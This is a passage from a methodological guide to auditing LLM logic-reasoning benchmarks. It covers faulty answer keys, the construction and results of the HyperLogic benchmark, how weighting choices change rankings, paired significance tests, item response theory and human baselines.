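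If the reported overlap in failures is roughly right, a small model's failures predict quite well which questions a larger one will fail. Liu and colleagues conclude that both models share the same fundamental limits on reasoning. However, models of every size would also fail questions with wrong answer keys, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the limits are in the models.

### Telling hard items from faulty ones

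The most direct check is to have people answer the filtered items. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) tested 120 people and eight models on 160 of αNLI's filtered test items. The models' accuracy ranged from 82.5% to 89.4%, and the people averaged 78.8%. On the items that at least three quarters of the models failed, the people's accuracy was only 48.7%.

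Arthur takes people's average score near 50% as evidence that people and models find the same reasoning difficult, but it could equally be a sign of bad items. People should score below 50% on items with a wrong answer key and usually above 50% on sound items, so an average near 50% may come from a mixture of the two.

Another check is whether more reasoning helps. Arthur ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at low and high reasoning effort, and its accuracy on the 52 items people found hardest rose from 53.8% to 69.2%. Thinking longer shouldn't help much with an item whose answer key is arbitrary, so at least some of these items are hard but sound.

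If strong models from different developers all choose the same "wrong" option, the answer key is worth rechecking. If their answers are scattered, the item is more likely to be difficult or badly worded. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, describes a simple version of this check, a manual review of every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. The review found two wrong keys. The remaining questions were hard, needed an image or referred to another question. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a similar review of 27 items that every model in a panel got wrong. Some were mislabeled, and at least one was a matter of judgment.

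Liu and colleagues don't report a check like this for LogiEval-Hard, but they have some of the data for one. Many LogiEval questions come with the share of test-takers who answered correctly. If most test-takers chose the official answer, it is probably right even when most models missed it. A reviewer could start with the questions that most test-takers and most models missed.

### Hardening items without answering them

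The other approach is to make items harder and work out the answers separately. LogiHard rewrites exam questions by a fixed rule, though it keeps any errors in the original answer key. *HyperLogic*, a Chinese benchmark from researchers at Fudan University and Tencent, starts with new questions and derives its own answers.

Undergraduates who had studied logic wrote 228 short problems, called *seeds*, about topics like travel plans, course selection and security alerts. AI agents in four roles then rewrote each seed. A "decider" planned how to make it harder, one agent rewrote the background, and another wrote the questions. A reviewer judged the result without seeing any answers and either approved it or sent it back. The agents never produced an official answer, so they could write problems they couldn't solve themselves.

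The decider works from one of two lists of strategies. The strategies on the first list produce the Base set, mostly by making the reasoning longer. Those on the second produce the Hard set from Base items by making the search space larger.

| Set | Strategy | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Branching | several routes to the same result, such as different ways to be eligible |
| Base | Distractor premise | information that resembles the decisive evidence but settles nothing |
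| Base | Counterfactual variant | a question that changes one fact, so the solver has to work out the consequences again |
| Base | Aliases | several names or descriptions for the same person or thing |
| Hard | Global coupling | a rule that links many unknowns, such as "exactly four people are eligible" |
| Hard | Cyclic truth | speakers whose honesty depends on what others say about them |
| Hard | Coupled states | permissions that depend on a person's role and on dates |
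| Hard | Minimality core | a request for a smallest set, such as the fewest changes that would make a claim true |

Coupling the variables in a problem prevents a solver from splitting it into independent parts. Suppose ten employees can each have one of three roles. If every rule concerns one employee, a solver has 30 employee-role pairs to check. If the rules tie the employees' roles together, it may have to consider all 3^10 = 59,049 combinations.

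A minimality core question might give five statements: Ben comes to the party; Ben comes only if Ana does; Ana and Carl don't both come; Carl comes; Dan comes. The first four form a *minimal explanation core* because they contradict each other, but removing any one of them removes the contradiction. The fifth is not in the core because it plays no part in the contradiction.

The finished Base set has 195 items with 922 sub-questions and backgrounds of about 3,300 Chinese characters each. The Hard set has 100 items, each with one question and a background of about 8,700 characters.

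### Deriving and checking the answers

Two agents, one running GPT-5.6 Sol and the other Claude Opus 5, independently translate each finished item into a formal model. The formal model consists of the unknowns, the values each can take and the rules that connect them. A *world* is an assignment of values to all the unknowns that breaks no rule. Solvers then answer each question by examining the worlds.

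Suppose Ben comes to a party only if Ana does, at least one of Ben and Carl comes, and Ana and Carl don't both come. Two worlds satisfy these rules. In one, Ana and Ben come, and in the other, Carl comes alone. It is *possible* that Carl comes, because he comes in at least one world. It is not *necessary* that Ana comes, because she comes in only one of the two worlds. If the question is how many guest lists are allowed, the answer is two.

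A human logic expert then reviews both translations with help from an AI agent. Automated checks look for sentences that the translation ignores and for worlds that it allows but the text forbids. To find rules that an agent invented, a program removes one rule at a time and lists the additional worlds this allows. If the text permits such a world, the rule was too strict.

| Translations at first | Outcome of the review | Share |
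|---|---|---|
| Same answer | both correct | 58.7% |
| Same answer | both needed correction | 27.0% |
| Same answer | text ambiguous | 14.3% |
| Different answers | one needed correction | 81.1% |
| Different answers | both needed correction | 5.3% |
| Different answers | same answer in different notation | 9.5% |
| Different answers | text ambiguous | 4.2% |

When two strong models agreed on an answer, it still needed correction 27% of the time, so agreement between models is not enough to establish an answer key. The researchers don't report the number of questions in each group. The smallest group sizes that fit the percentages are 63 and 95, so the 27% may represent only 17 corrected answers.

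### Results on the seeds and the harder sets

Seven models answered every item three times at their highest reasoning settings. A Base item counted as correct only if every sub-question was answered correctly. On the Hard set, the researchers also tested the models as agents that could write and run code, with and without the software library that had produced the official answers.

| Model | Seeds | Base | Hard, no tools | Hard, code | Hard, code and library |
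|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.8% | 77.6% | 13.7% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5% | 74.2% | 15.6% | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.6% | 57.9% | 4.0% | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 87.0% | 52.5% | 12.0% | 39.3% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.9% | 51.8% | 9.3% | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.3% | 45.6% | 3.0% | 20.7% | 31.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 85.8% | 44.6% | 5.0% | 26.0% | 33.7% |

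The models scored within 5.9 points of one another on the students' seed questions but 33 points apart on the Base set. Hardening the questions therefore revealed differences between the models, even though items were not chosen according to which model failed them.

Some of the spread in scores has other causes. GLM-5.3 ran out of space before giving a usable answer in 99 of its 585 attempts. It scored about 55% on the attempts it finished, which would move it from sixth place to fourth, just ahead of Grok 4.6. All-or-nothing scoring also widens the gaps between models, which are smaller on single sub-questions, where the best and worst models are 25 points apart.

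Another model sorted the mistakes on the Base set into types. For six of the seven models, missed valid cases made up 41% to 50% of errors, at least 2.4 times the share from including invalid cases. GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception, with 23% of its errors from missing valid cases and 27% from including invalid ones. Misread rules caused only 12% to 26% of each model's errors.

Models may have missed some cases because they stopped too early. On the hardest third of the Base items, Claude Opus 5 typically wrote about 73,000 tokens when it was right and 9,500 when it was wrong. But longer reasoning didn't always help. GLM-5.3 wrote more than twice as much as Claude on a typical item and did far worse.

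### Do the mistakes cluster?

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 92.6% of the Base sub-questions correctly but only 77.6% of the items. An item has 4.7 sub-questions on average, so if mistakes were independent, the model would get all of them right about 0.926^4.7 = 70% of the time. Its actual score is higher, so its mistakes are somewhat clustered in the same items. The gap between actual and predicted scores is larger for the other models.

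| Model | Sub-questions correct | Items correct if mistakes were independent | Items correct | Mistakes per failed item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 70% | 77.6% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 57% | 74.2% | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.6% | 38% | 57.9% | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82.9% | 41% | 52.5% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.2% | 37% | 51.8% | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.2% | 15% | 45.6% | 2.9 |
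| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% | 23% | 44.6% | 2.3 |

Clustering is expected because the sub-questions of an item share a background, and one misread rule can lead to several wrong answers. Unfinished attempts also inflate GLM-5.3's figure, because they count as wrong on every sub-question. Of the items GPT-5.6 Sol fails, 70% have just one wrong answer. The researchers call such failures narrow, but the share would be about 86% if mistakes were independent.

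Because the 922 sub-questions are clustered, they also carry less information than 922 separate items would. A curator should report both sub-question and whole-item scores, since the two can rank models differently. Grok 4.6 did slightly better than Kimi K3 on sub-questions, but Kimi did better on whole items.

### Allowing code and solvers

Without tools, a model must both understand the text and search through the possibilities itself. With a computer, it can leave the search to a program, so its score depends more on whether it translates the text correctly. The agents had a shell, internet access and three hours per attempt. Code raised every model's score on the Hard set by 17 to 40 points, but the best score was only 57.0%.

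Most of the agents wrote ordinary Python programs that tried combinations one by one, even though they were free to install a solver. Giving them a solver library and its manual helped five models and hurt two. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to count the possible outcomes of a set of payments. Its own program gave the correct answer, 55,002. When it used the library, it encoded a rule about frozen funds incorrectly, so the solver returned the exact count for a different problem, 63,092.

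Questions about minimal explanation cores were the hardest, at 15.3% with or without the library. The model has to find a contradictory set of rules and show that each rule in the set is needed. A program that only lists valid worlds doesn't do this.

Curators should report scores with and without tools separately because the two measure different skills. An agent with internet access could also find the answers online once someone publishes them.

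### Who wrote the key?

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 wrote the translations used for the answer key, and they ranked first and second on the Base set. They may have ranked highest because they are the strongest models, but if both misread a sentence in the same way and the expert missed it, the key would contain their mistake and they would get credit for repeating it. The researchers acknowledge that shared misreadings may remain. They could measure the effect by having a sample of the items translated by a model outside the comparison, or by people who haven't seen the existing translations.

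The grading has a similar weakness, because DeepSeek V4 Pro, another of the seven models, judged whether each answer matched the key. Claude's scores on the Base set and on the Hard set without tools also exclude items its service refused to answer, so they cover slightly different questions from the other models' scores.

The Hard set has 100 items, so a score near 57% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Claude's lead when using code is probably real, but the order of the models without tools is mostly noise. All the items are in Chinese, so the results may partly reflect how well each model reads long Chinese texts. An English version would need its own check, since a translator can easily change the logic of a rule.

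The method also works only for problems with a finite list of possibilities and rules precise enough for a solver, such as a puzzle about shifts and permissions. It can't produce the answer key for a question about which finding would most weaken an argument, because no solver can rank the options.

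## How is a combined score checked before it is trusted?

A combined benchmark usually gives each model one score. That score depends on how the curators weight the parts, how many items they include, and whether the reference answers are correct. Curators can check all three before they publish a ranking.

### Averaging over items or over datasets

An average over items lets the largest datasets dominate, while an average over datasets gives each one the same weight. GLoRE's headline score is an average over datasets. The scores and dataset sizes that Liu and colleagues published also give the average over items, in which HELP, the monotonicity set, has 49% of the weight:

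| | Average over datasets | Average over items |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.3% | 53.9% |
| ChatGPT | 52.1% | 48.4% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 47.8% | 45.5% |

The ranking stays the same, but GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT shrinks from 14.2 points to 5.5, and the gap between GPT-4 and people grows from 16.4 points to 30.1. Most of the change comes from HELP, where GPT-4 scored only 46.0%.

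One tiny dataset can sway an average over datasets. RoBERTa scored 90.0% on NaN-NLI, the negation test, which has 259 items. Without NaN-NLI, ChatGPT's average lead over RoBERTa would be 7.8 points instead of 4.3. A source that supplies several datasets also counts more than once. Three of GLoRE's twelve datasets come from the Chinese civil service examination, so that exam accounts for a quarter of the average's weight.

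Textual entailment makes up more than half of the questions in LogiEval, and the choice of weights changes how the models rank. The table compares Liu and colleagues' published totals with two averages calculated from their scores on the ten question types. Ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Published total | Recalculated over items | Average over the ten kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% (1) | 82.4% (2) | 82.0% (3) |
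| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 80.8% (2) | 79.1% (7) | 82.1% (2) |
| QwQ-32B | 80.3% (3) | 79.7% (6) | 79.3% (6) |
| o4-mini | 79.8% (4) | 80.5% (3=) | 81.5% (4) |
| Grok 3 | 79.6% (5) | 80.1% (5) | 82.3% (1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.1% (6) | 80.5% (3=) | 79.2% (7) |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.7% (7) | 82.5% (1) | 80.3% (5) |

Grok 3 rises from fifth to first when each kind of question counts equally. Equal weighting cuts textual entailment, where Grok 3 came fifth of the seven models with 77.8%, from more than half of the score to a tenth. It also gives much more weight to artificial languages and odd one out, where Grok 3 came first.

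The first two columns should match but don't. Qwen3-235B is last in the published totals and first in the recalculated ones, while its scores by reasoning type imply a third figure, 76.9%. Even if the totals leave out the 65 or so development questions, that can't explain a 3.8-point difference, because those questions are only 1% of the benchmark. At least one of the published tables must contain errors, and these errors are larger than the 2.7-point gap between the best and worst published totals. Recalculating the totals from their parts takes a few minutes and would have revealed the mismatch.

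Neither way of averaging is correct in general. A curator should choose the weights for a stated reason before seeing any scores, and publish the score for each part so that others can try different weights. If two reasonable sets of weights put different models first, the benchmark hasn't shown which model is better.

### How much can 200 items show?

A score of 85% on 200 items has a margin of error of about 5 points. Comparing two models on the same test requires the margin of error for the difference between their scores, which depends on how often the models disagree.

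Suppose model A gets 170 of 200 items right (85%) and model B gets 160 (80%). If they had answered separate sets of 200 items, the difference would be 5 points with a margin of 7.4, so it could easily be chance. If they answered the same items, the curator can compare them item by item. Items that both got right or both got wrong don't help to decide which is better. Let *b* be the number that only A got right, *c* the number that only B got right, and *n* the number of items. The margin on the difference is about

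1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The same two scores can lead to different conclusions:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models make similar mistakes | 157 | 13 | 3 | 27 | 5 ± 3.9 points |
| Models make different mistakes | 140 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 ± 6.9 points |

*McNemar's test* calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if the models were equally good. Each disagreement would then be equally likely to favor either model. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would happen about 2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about 20% of the time. So A is probably better in the first case, but the second case doesn't show which model is better.

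A lead of fewer than six items can never pass the usual 5% threshold. Even if there were only five disagreements and A won them all, the probability would be 6.25%. On 200 items, this means a lead under 3 points can't pass.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula that a curator can use in advance to calculate the smallest difference between two models that a study would detect 80% of the time. At the 5% significance threshold, this is about 2.8 × √(d/n), where *d* is the share of items on which the models disagree and *n* is the number of items. With 200 items, it is 5.6 points if the models disagree on 8% of items and 9.9 points if they disagree on 25%. A finding of "no significant difference" on 200 items is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal.

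*PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items, reports this calculation for its leaderboard. Its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average, so with a stricter 1% threshold the test can only detect differences of about 3.6 points or more. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points, so the benchmark can't rank them.

Paired comparison needs each model's result on every item, not just its final score. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, uses unpaired tests, which are less sensitive, when only totals are public. Curators should therefore publish each model's item-level results.

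A combined score's margin of error depends on how its datasets are weighted. GPT-4's average over GLoRE's 72,848 items has a margin of about 0.4 points, but the average of its 12 dataset scores has a margin of about 0.9. The three smallest datasets contain 1% of the items but account for two thirds of the variance in the dataset average. A few hundred more items in AR-LSAT would noticeably reduce that average's margin, while adding items to HELP would barely change it.

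### Item response theory

Accuracy treats every item alike. *Item response theory* (IRT), which examiners developed for human tests, estimates the properties of each item along with the ability of each test-taker. Its three-parameter version gives the probability that a model with ability θ answers an item correctly:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the model's **ability**, on a scale where 0 is usually the average of the group and 1 is one standard deviation.
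- *b* is the item's **difficulty**, the ability at which the probability is halfway between *c* and 1.
- *a* is its **discrimination**, which sets how steeply the probability rises with ability.
- *c* is the **guessing** parameter, the probability that even a very weak model gets the item right.

If a four-option item has difficulty 1, discrimination 2 and a guessing parameter of 0.25, a model with ability 2 answers it correctly with probability 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^−2), or about 91%. The table compares this item with one that differs only in discrimination.

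| Model's ability | Discrimination 2 | Discrimination 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 53% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 91% | 72% |

The first item separates the models much better. An item with a wrong answer key often has low discrimination, since strong models have no advantage on it.

IRT also makes *adaptive testing* possible, in which each model gets items suited to its level. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the next item that would tell it most. The usual measure of this is *Fisher information*:

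I(θ) = (slope of P at θ)² / (P(θ)(1 − P(θ)))

The item with discrimination 2 has information 0.11 for a model of ability 0, 0.60 at ability 1 and 0.30 at ability 2. The standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.3 requires a total of about 11. The program stops once the error is small enough. Each model has then answered different items, so only the ability estimates are comparable, not the raw accuracies.

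### How many models does it take?

A curator needs answers from many test-takers to estimate the parameters. Exams have thousands, but a benchmark may have only a dozen models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) notes that 200 or more respondents are recommended even for the two-parameter version, which leaves out guessing. With 15 models, its two-parameter fit failed to converge and produced absurd values. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) found that ordinary IRT gave unusable item parameters with 50 models. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve this because, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, repetition reduces the noise in one model's answers but adds no independent respondents.

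*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had enough data to fit the three-parameter version because it used public results from more than 3,000 models. The fit was acceptable or good on all five general benchmarks it covered. The adaptive test then needed between 30 and 89 items per benchmark. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, ability estimates from 41 items differed by 0.157 on average from those based on the full bank of 5,600.

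They also report that 23% to 31% of the models moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Ten places is a tiny shift in a ranking of 3,000 models.

### LogiHard's assigned parameters

LogiHard, the framework that rewrites exam options as compound statements, also has an adaptive test with the three-parameter formula. But Liu and colleagues did not estimate difficulty or discrimination from many models' answers. They calculated difficulty from the reasoning that one model, Kimi K2.5, wrote while solving the question:

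b = (S − 72)/54 + 0.1(λ − 2) + log₁₀(L) − 3.17 + (σ − 100)/200

S is the "Gold Score", a weighted sum of nine features such as changes of mind and the number of deduction steps. λ is the number of logical connectives per 100 tokens, L is the length of the reasoning in tokens, and σ is the number of segments in the reasoning. For a question with S = 30, λ = 4, L = 10,000 and σ = 150, the difficulty is −0.78 + 0.20 + 0.83 + 0.25 = 0.50. If Kimi had used only 1,000 tokens, it would be −0.50.

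The Gold Score has little effect on the difficulty the formula gives. Going from the lowest score in the collection (12.4) to the highest (34.8) changes the difficulty by only 0.41, less than half the effect of writing ten times as much. The constants 72 and 54 seem to belong to a different scale, since the average score is 23.2. Liu and colleagues report that the Gold Score correlates with human judgments of difficulty (0.67, compared with 0.72 for human selection), which supports the score but not the formula. GPT-5.4 also did better on questions chosen by Gold Score (52.4%) than on randomly chosen ones (48.2%), although it should do worse if the score measures difficulty.

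LogiHard sets an item's discrimination by its type of compound statement, at about 0.8 for the easiest tier, then 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. But harder types do not necessarily discriminate better. If strong and weak models all struggle with pairs of "not", those items discriminate badly. Fitted values can also vary far more than LogiHard's. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks.

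These choices make LogiHard's headline ability losses hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that ability fell by 1.90 on average between ordinary and compound items. In a properly fitted model, a format that is harder for everyone would raise item difficulty and leave ability unchanged. But Kimi reasoned from the questions as they were before transformation, so the formula can't account for the new format. The extra difficulty therefore appears as lost ability, and the reported loss mostly restates the fall in accuracy.

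The paper prints the information formula as a²P(1 − P), which is correct only when there is no guessing. For the example item with discrimination 2 and a model of ability 0, the formula gives 0.90 instead of 0.11. If the program uses this formula, it will tend to give weak models items too hard for them.

The reported savings also conflict with the scores. Liu and colleagues write that 12 to 22 items per set were enough, but no test that short could produce the scores that eleven of the twelve models got on ordinary items. GPT-5.4's 57.45%, for example, requires at least 47 items (27 correct).

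### Fluid Benchmarking: choosing from existing items

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the two-parameter version to estimate item parameters from the answers of 102 models on a public leaderboard. Their program then picks the most informative items from existing benchmarks. They tested it with six general benchmarks on snapshots of six models saved during training.

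To check whether the scores were valid beyond the test, they used each model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten items, the average error was 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for accuracy on ten random items. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1, so the method helps most when the test is short. Most of the improvement came from the IRT scoring, while choosing items adaptively mainly made scores fluctuate less between snapshots.

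The method also avoided mislabeled items without anyone looking for them. On average, a set of 100 random items contained 0.75 mislabeled ones, and a set of 100 adaptively chosen items contained 0.01.

Liu and colleagues object that Fluid Benchmarking can only be as good as its existing items, whereas LogiHard can generate new ones at any difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues concede part of this. The program gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the 102 models solved, so it can't measure a new model that is better than all 102. But a newly generated item has no record of answers, so its parameters can only be predicted, and LogiHard's predictions are untested. In the published experiment, LogiHard also chose from a fixed pool of 2,000 questions.

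A curator could generate items, give them to a large and varied group of models, fit the item parameters, and only then use adaptive testing. With only a dozen models, the curator is better off giving every model the same items and reporting accuracy with paired margins.

### Human baselines

GLoRE's human average of 82.75% combines results from different groups, such as the postgraduates who took LogiQA and the graduate students who took ReClor. The five co-authors who answered 150 of the LogiQA22 questions averaged 83%. Sampling only 150 questions gives that figure a margin of error of about 6 points, and the choice of people matters more, because five researchers who build logic benchmarks are likely to do better than most people. A statement that GPT-4 is 16 points below "humans" therefore compares it with a mix of groups, not with any one population.

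LogiEval has a better source, the pass rates of real test-takers, though its comparison with models is much weaker. Its table has five rows, each with a human pass rate and a model accuracy based on a sample of seven:

| Human pass rate | Model accuracy | Reported p-value | Chance of doing at least as well at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 6 of 7 | 0.0032 | 0.0002 |
| 31% | 0 of 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
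| 41% | 7 of 7 | below 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 63% | 0 of 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 7 of 7 | below 0.0001 | 0.32 |

The last p-value can't be right. Someone who answers 85% of such questions correctly would get seven out of seven about a third of the time. It is also unclear what the samples are. Liu and colleagues tested seven models, so each row may be one question that all seven answered, which would explain why four of the five rows are all correct or all wrong. In that case, the table compares people and models on five questions. Liu and colleagues also write that models consistently beat people on four-option argument analysis, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.2%, below the human average of 85.2%.

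Pass rates have limits even when the sample is large, because exam candidates have usually prepared, work under a time limit and may guess when time runs out. LogiHard's volunteers had no time limit, but their scores are not directly comparable with the models' because the volunteers all answered the same questions while each model got its own adaptive selection.

To get a useful human baseline, a curator should recruit people who did not work on the benchmark, describe who they are, and test them and the models on the same random sample of items. Reporting each person's score would show how much scores vary between people.

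### Checks in order

The order of the checks matters because the early ones remove or relabel items, which changes the results of the later ones.

1. **Review the answer keys.** A solver can check items with a formal version, as in the FOLIO audit, and experts have to check the rest, starting with the items that most strong models miss.
2. **Test models without the question.** If models score well above chance with only the answer options, or with the question and options but no premises, the curator should rewrite or drop the items they get right.
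3. **Measure agreement on reasoning types.** At least two annotators should label the same items independently, without seeing a model's suggestion. *Cohen's kappa* for two annotators, like the Fleiss' kappa used for larger groups, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). With LogiEval's mix of types, annotators who labeled at random in those proportions would agree 41% of the time. A kappa of 0.72, the figure that LogiEval reports, would then mean that two annotators agree on about 84% of items and disagree on one in six. It is doubtful, though, that LogiEval's figure refers to reasoning types at all. If agreement is low, the curator shouldn't publish scores by type.
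4. **Look for overlap between training and test sources.** Record the exam, website or program behind every item, then search for near-copies across the split. Results on test datasets with close relatives in the training half, like six of LogiGLUE's, should appear separately.
5. **Check that the benchmark separates models.** Run a varied panel of weak and strong models and compare them pair by pair. LogiEval's published totals for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini differ by 0.64 points, or about 40 questions. If the two models disagree on 20% of the questions, the benchmark can reliably detect only differences of about 1.6 points, so it can't tell them apart.

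The last check can also find faulty items. For each item, the curator calculates the correlation between a model getting it right and that model's total score. Li and colleagues dropped items with a correlation below 0.1, along with those that more than 95% of models got right. A negative correlation means weaker models do better on the item, often because the answer key is wrong, so the item should go back to the first check. The panel should exclude models that the benchmark will later rank, because otherwise their answers would help decide which items count.
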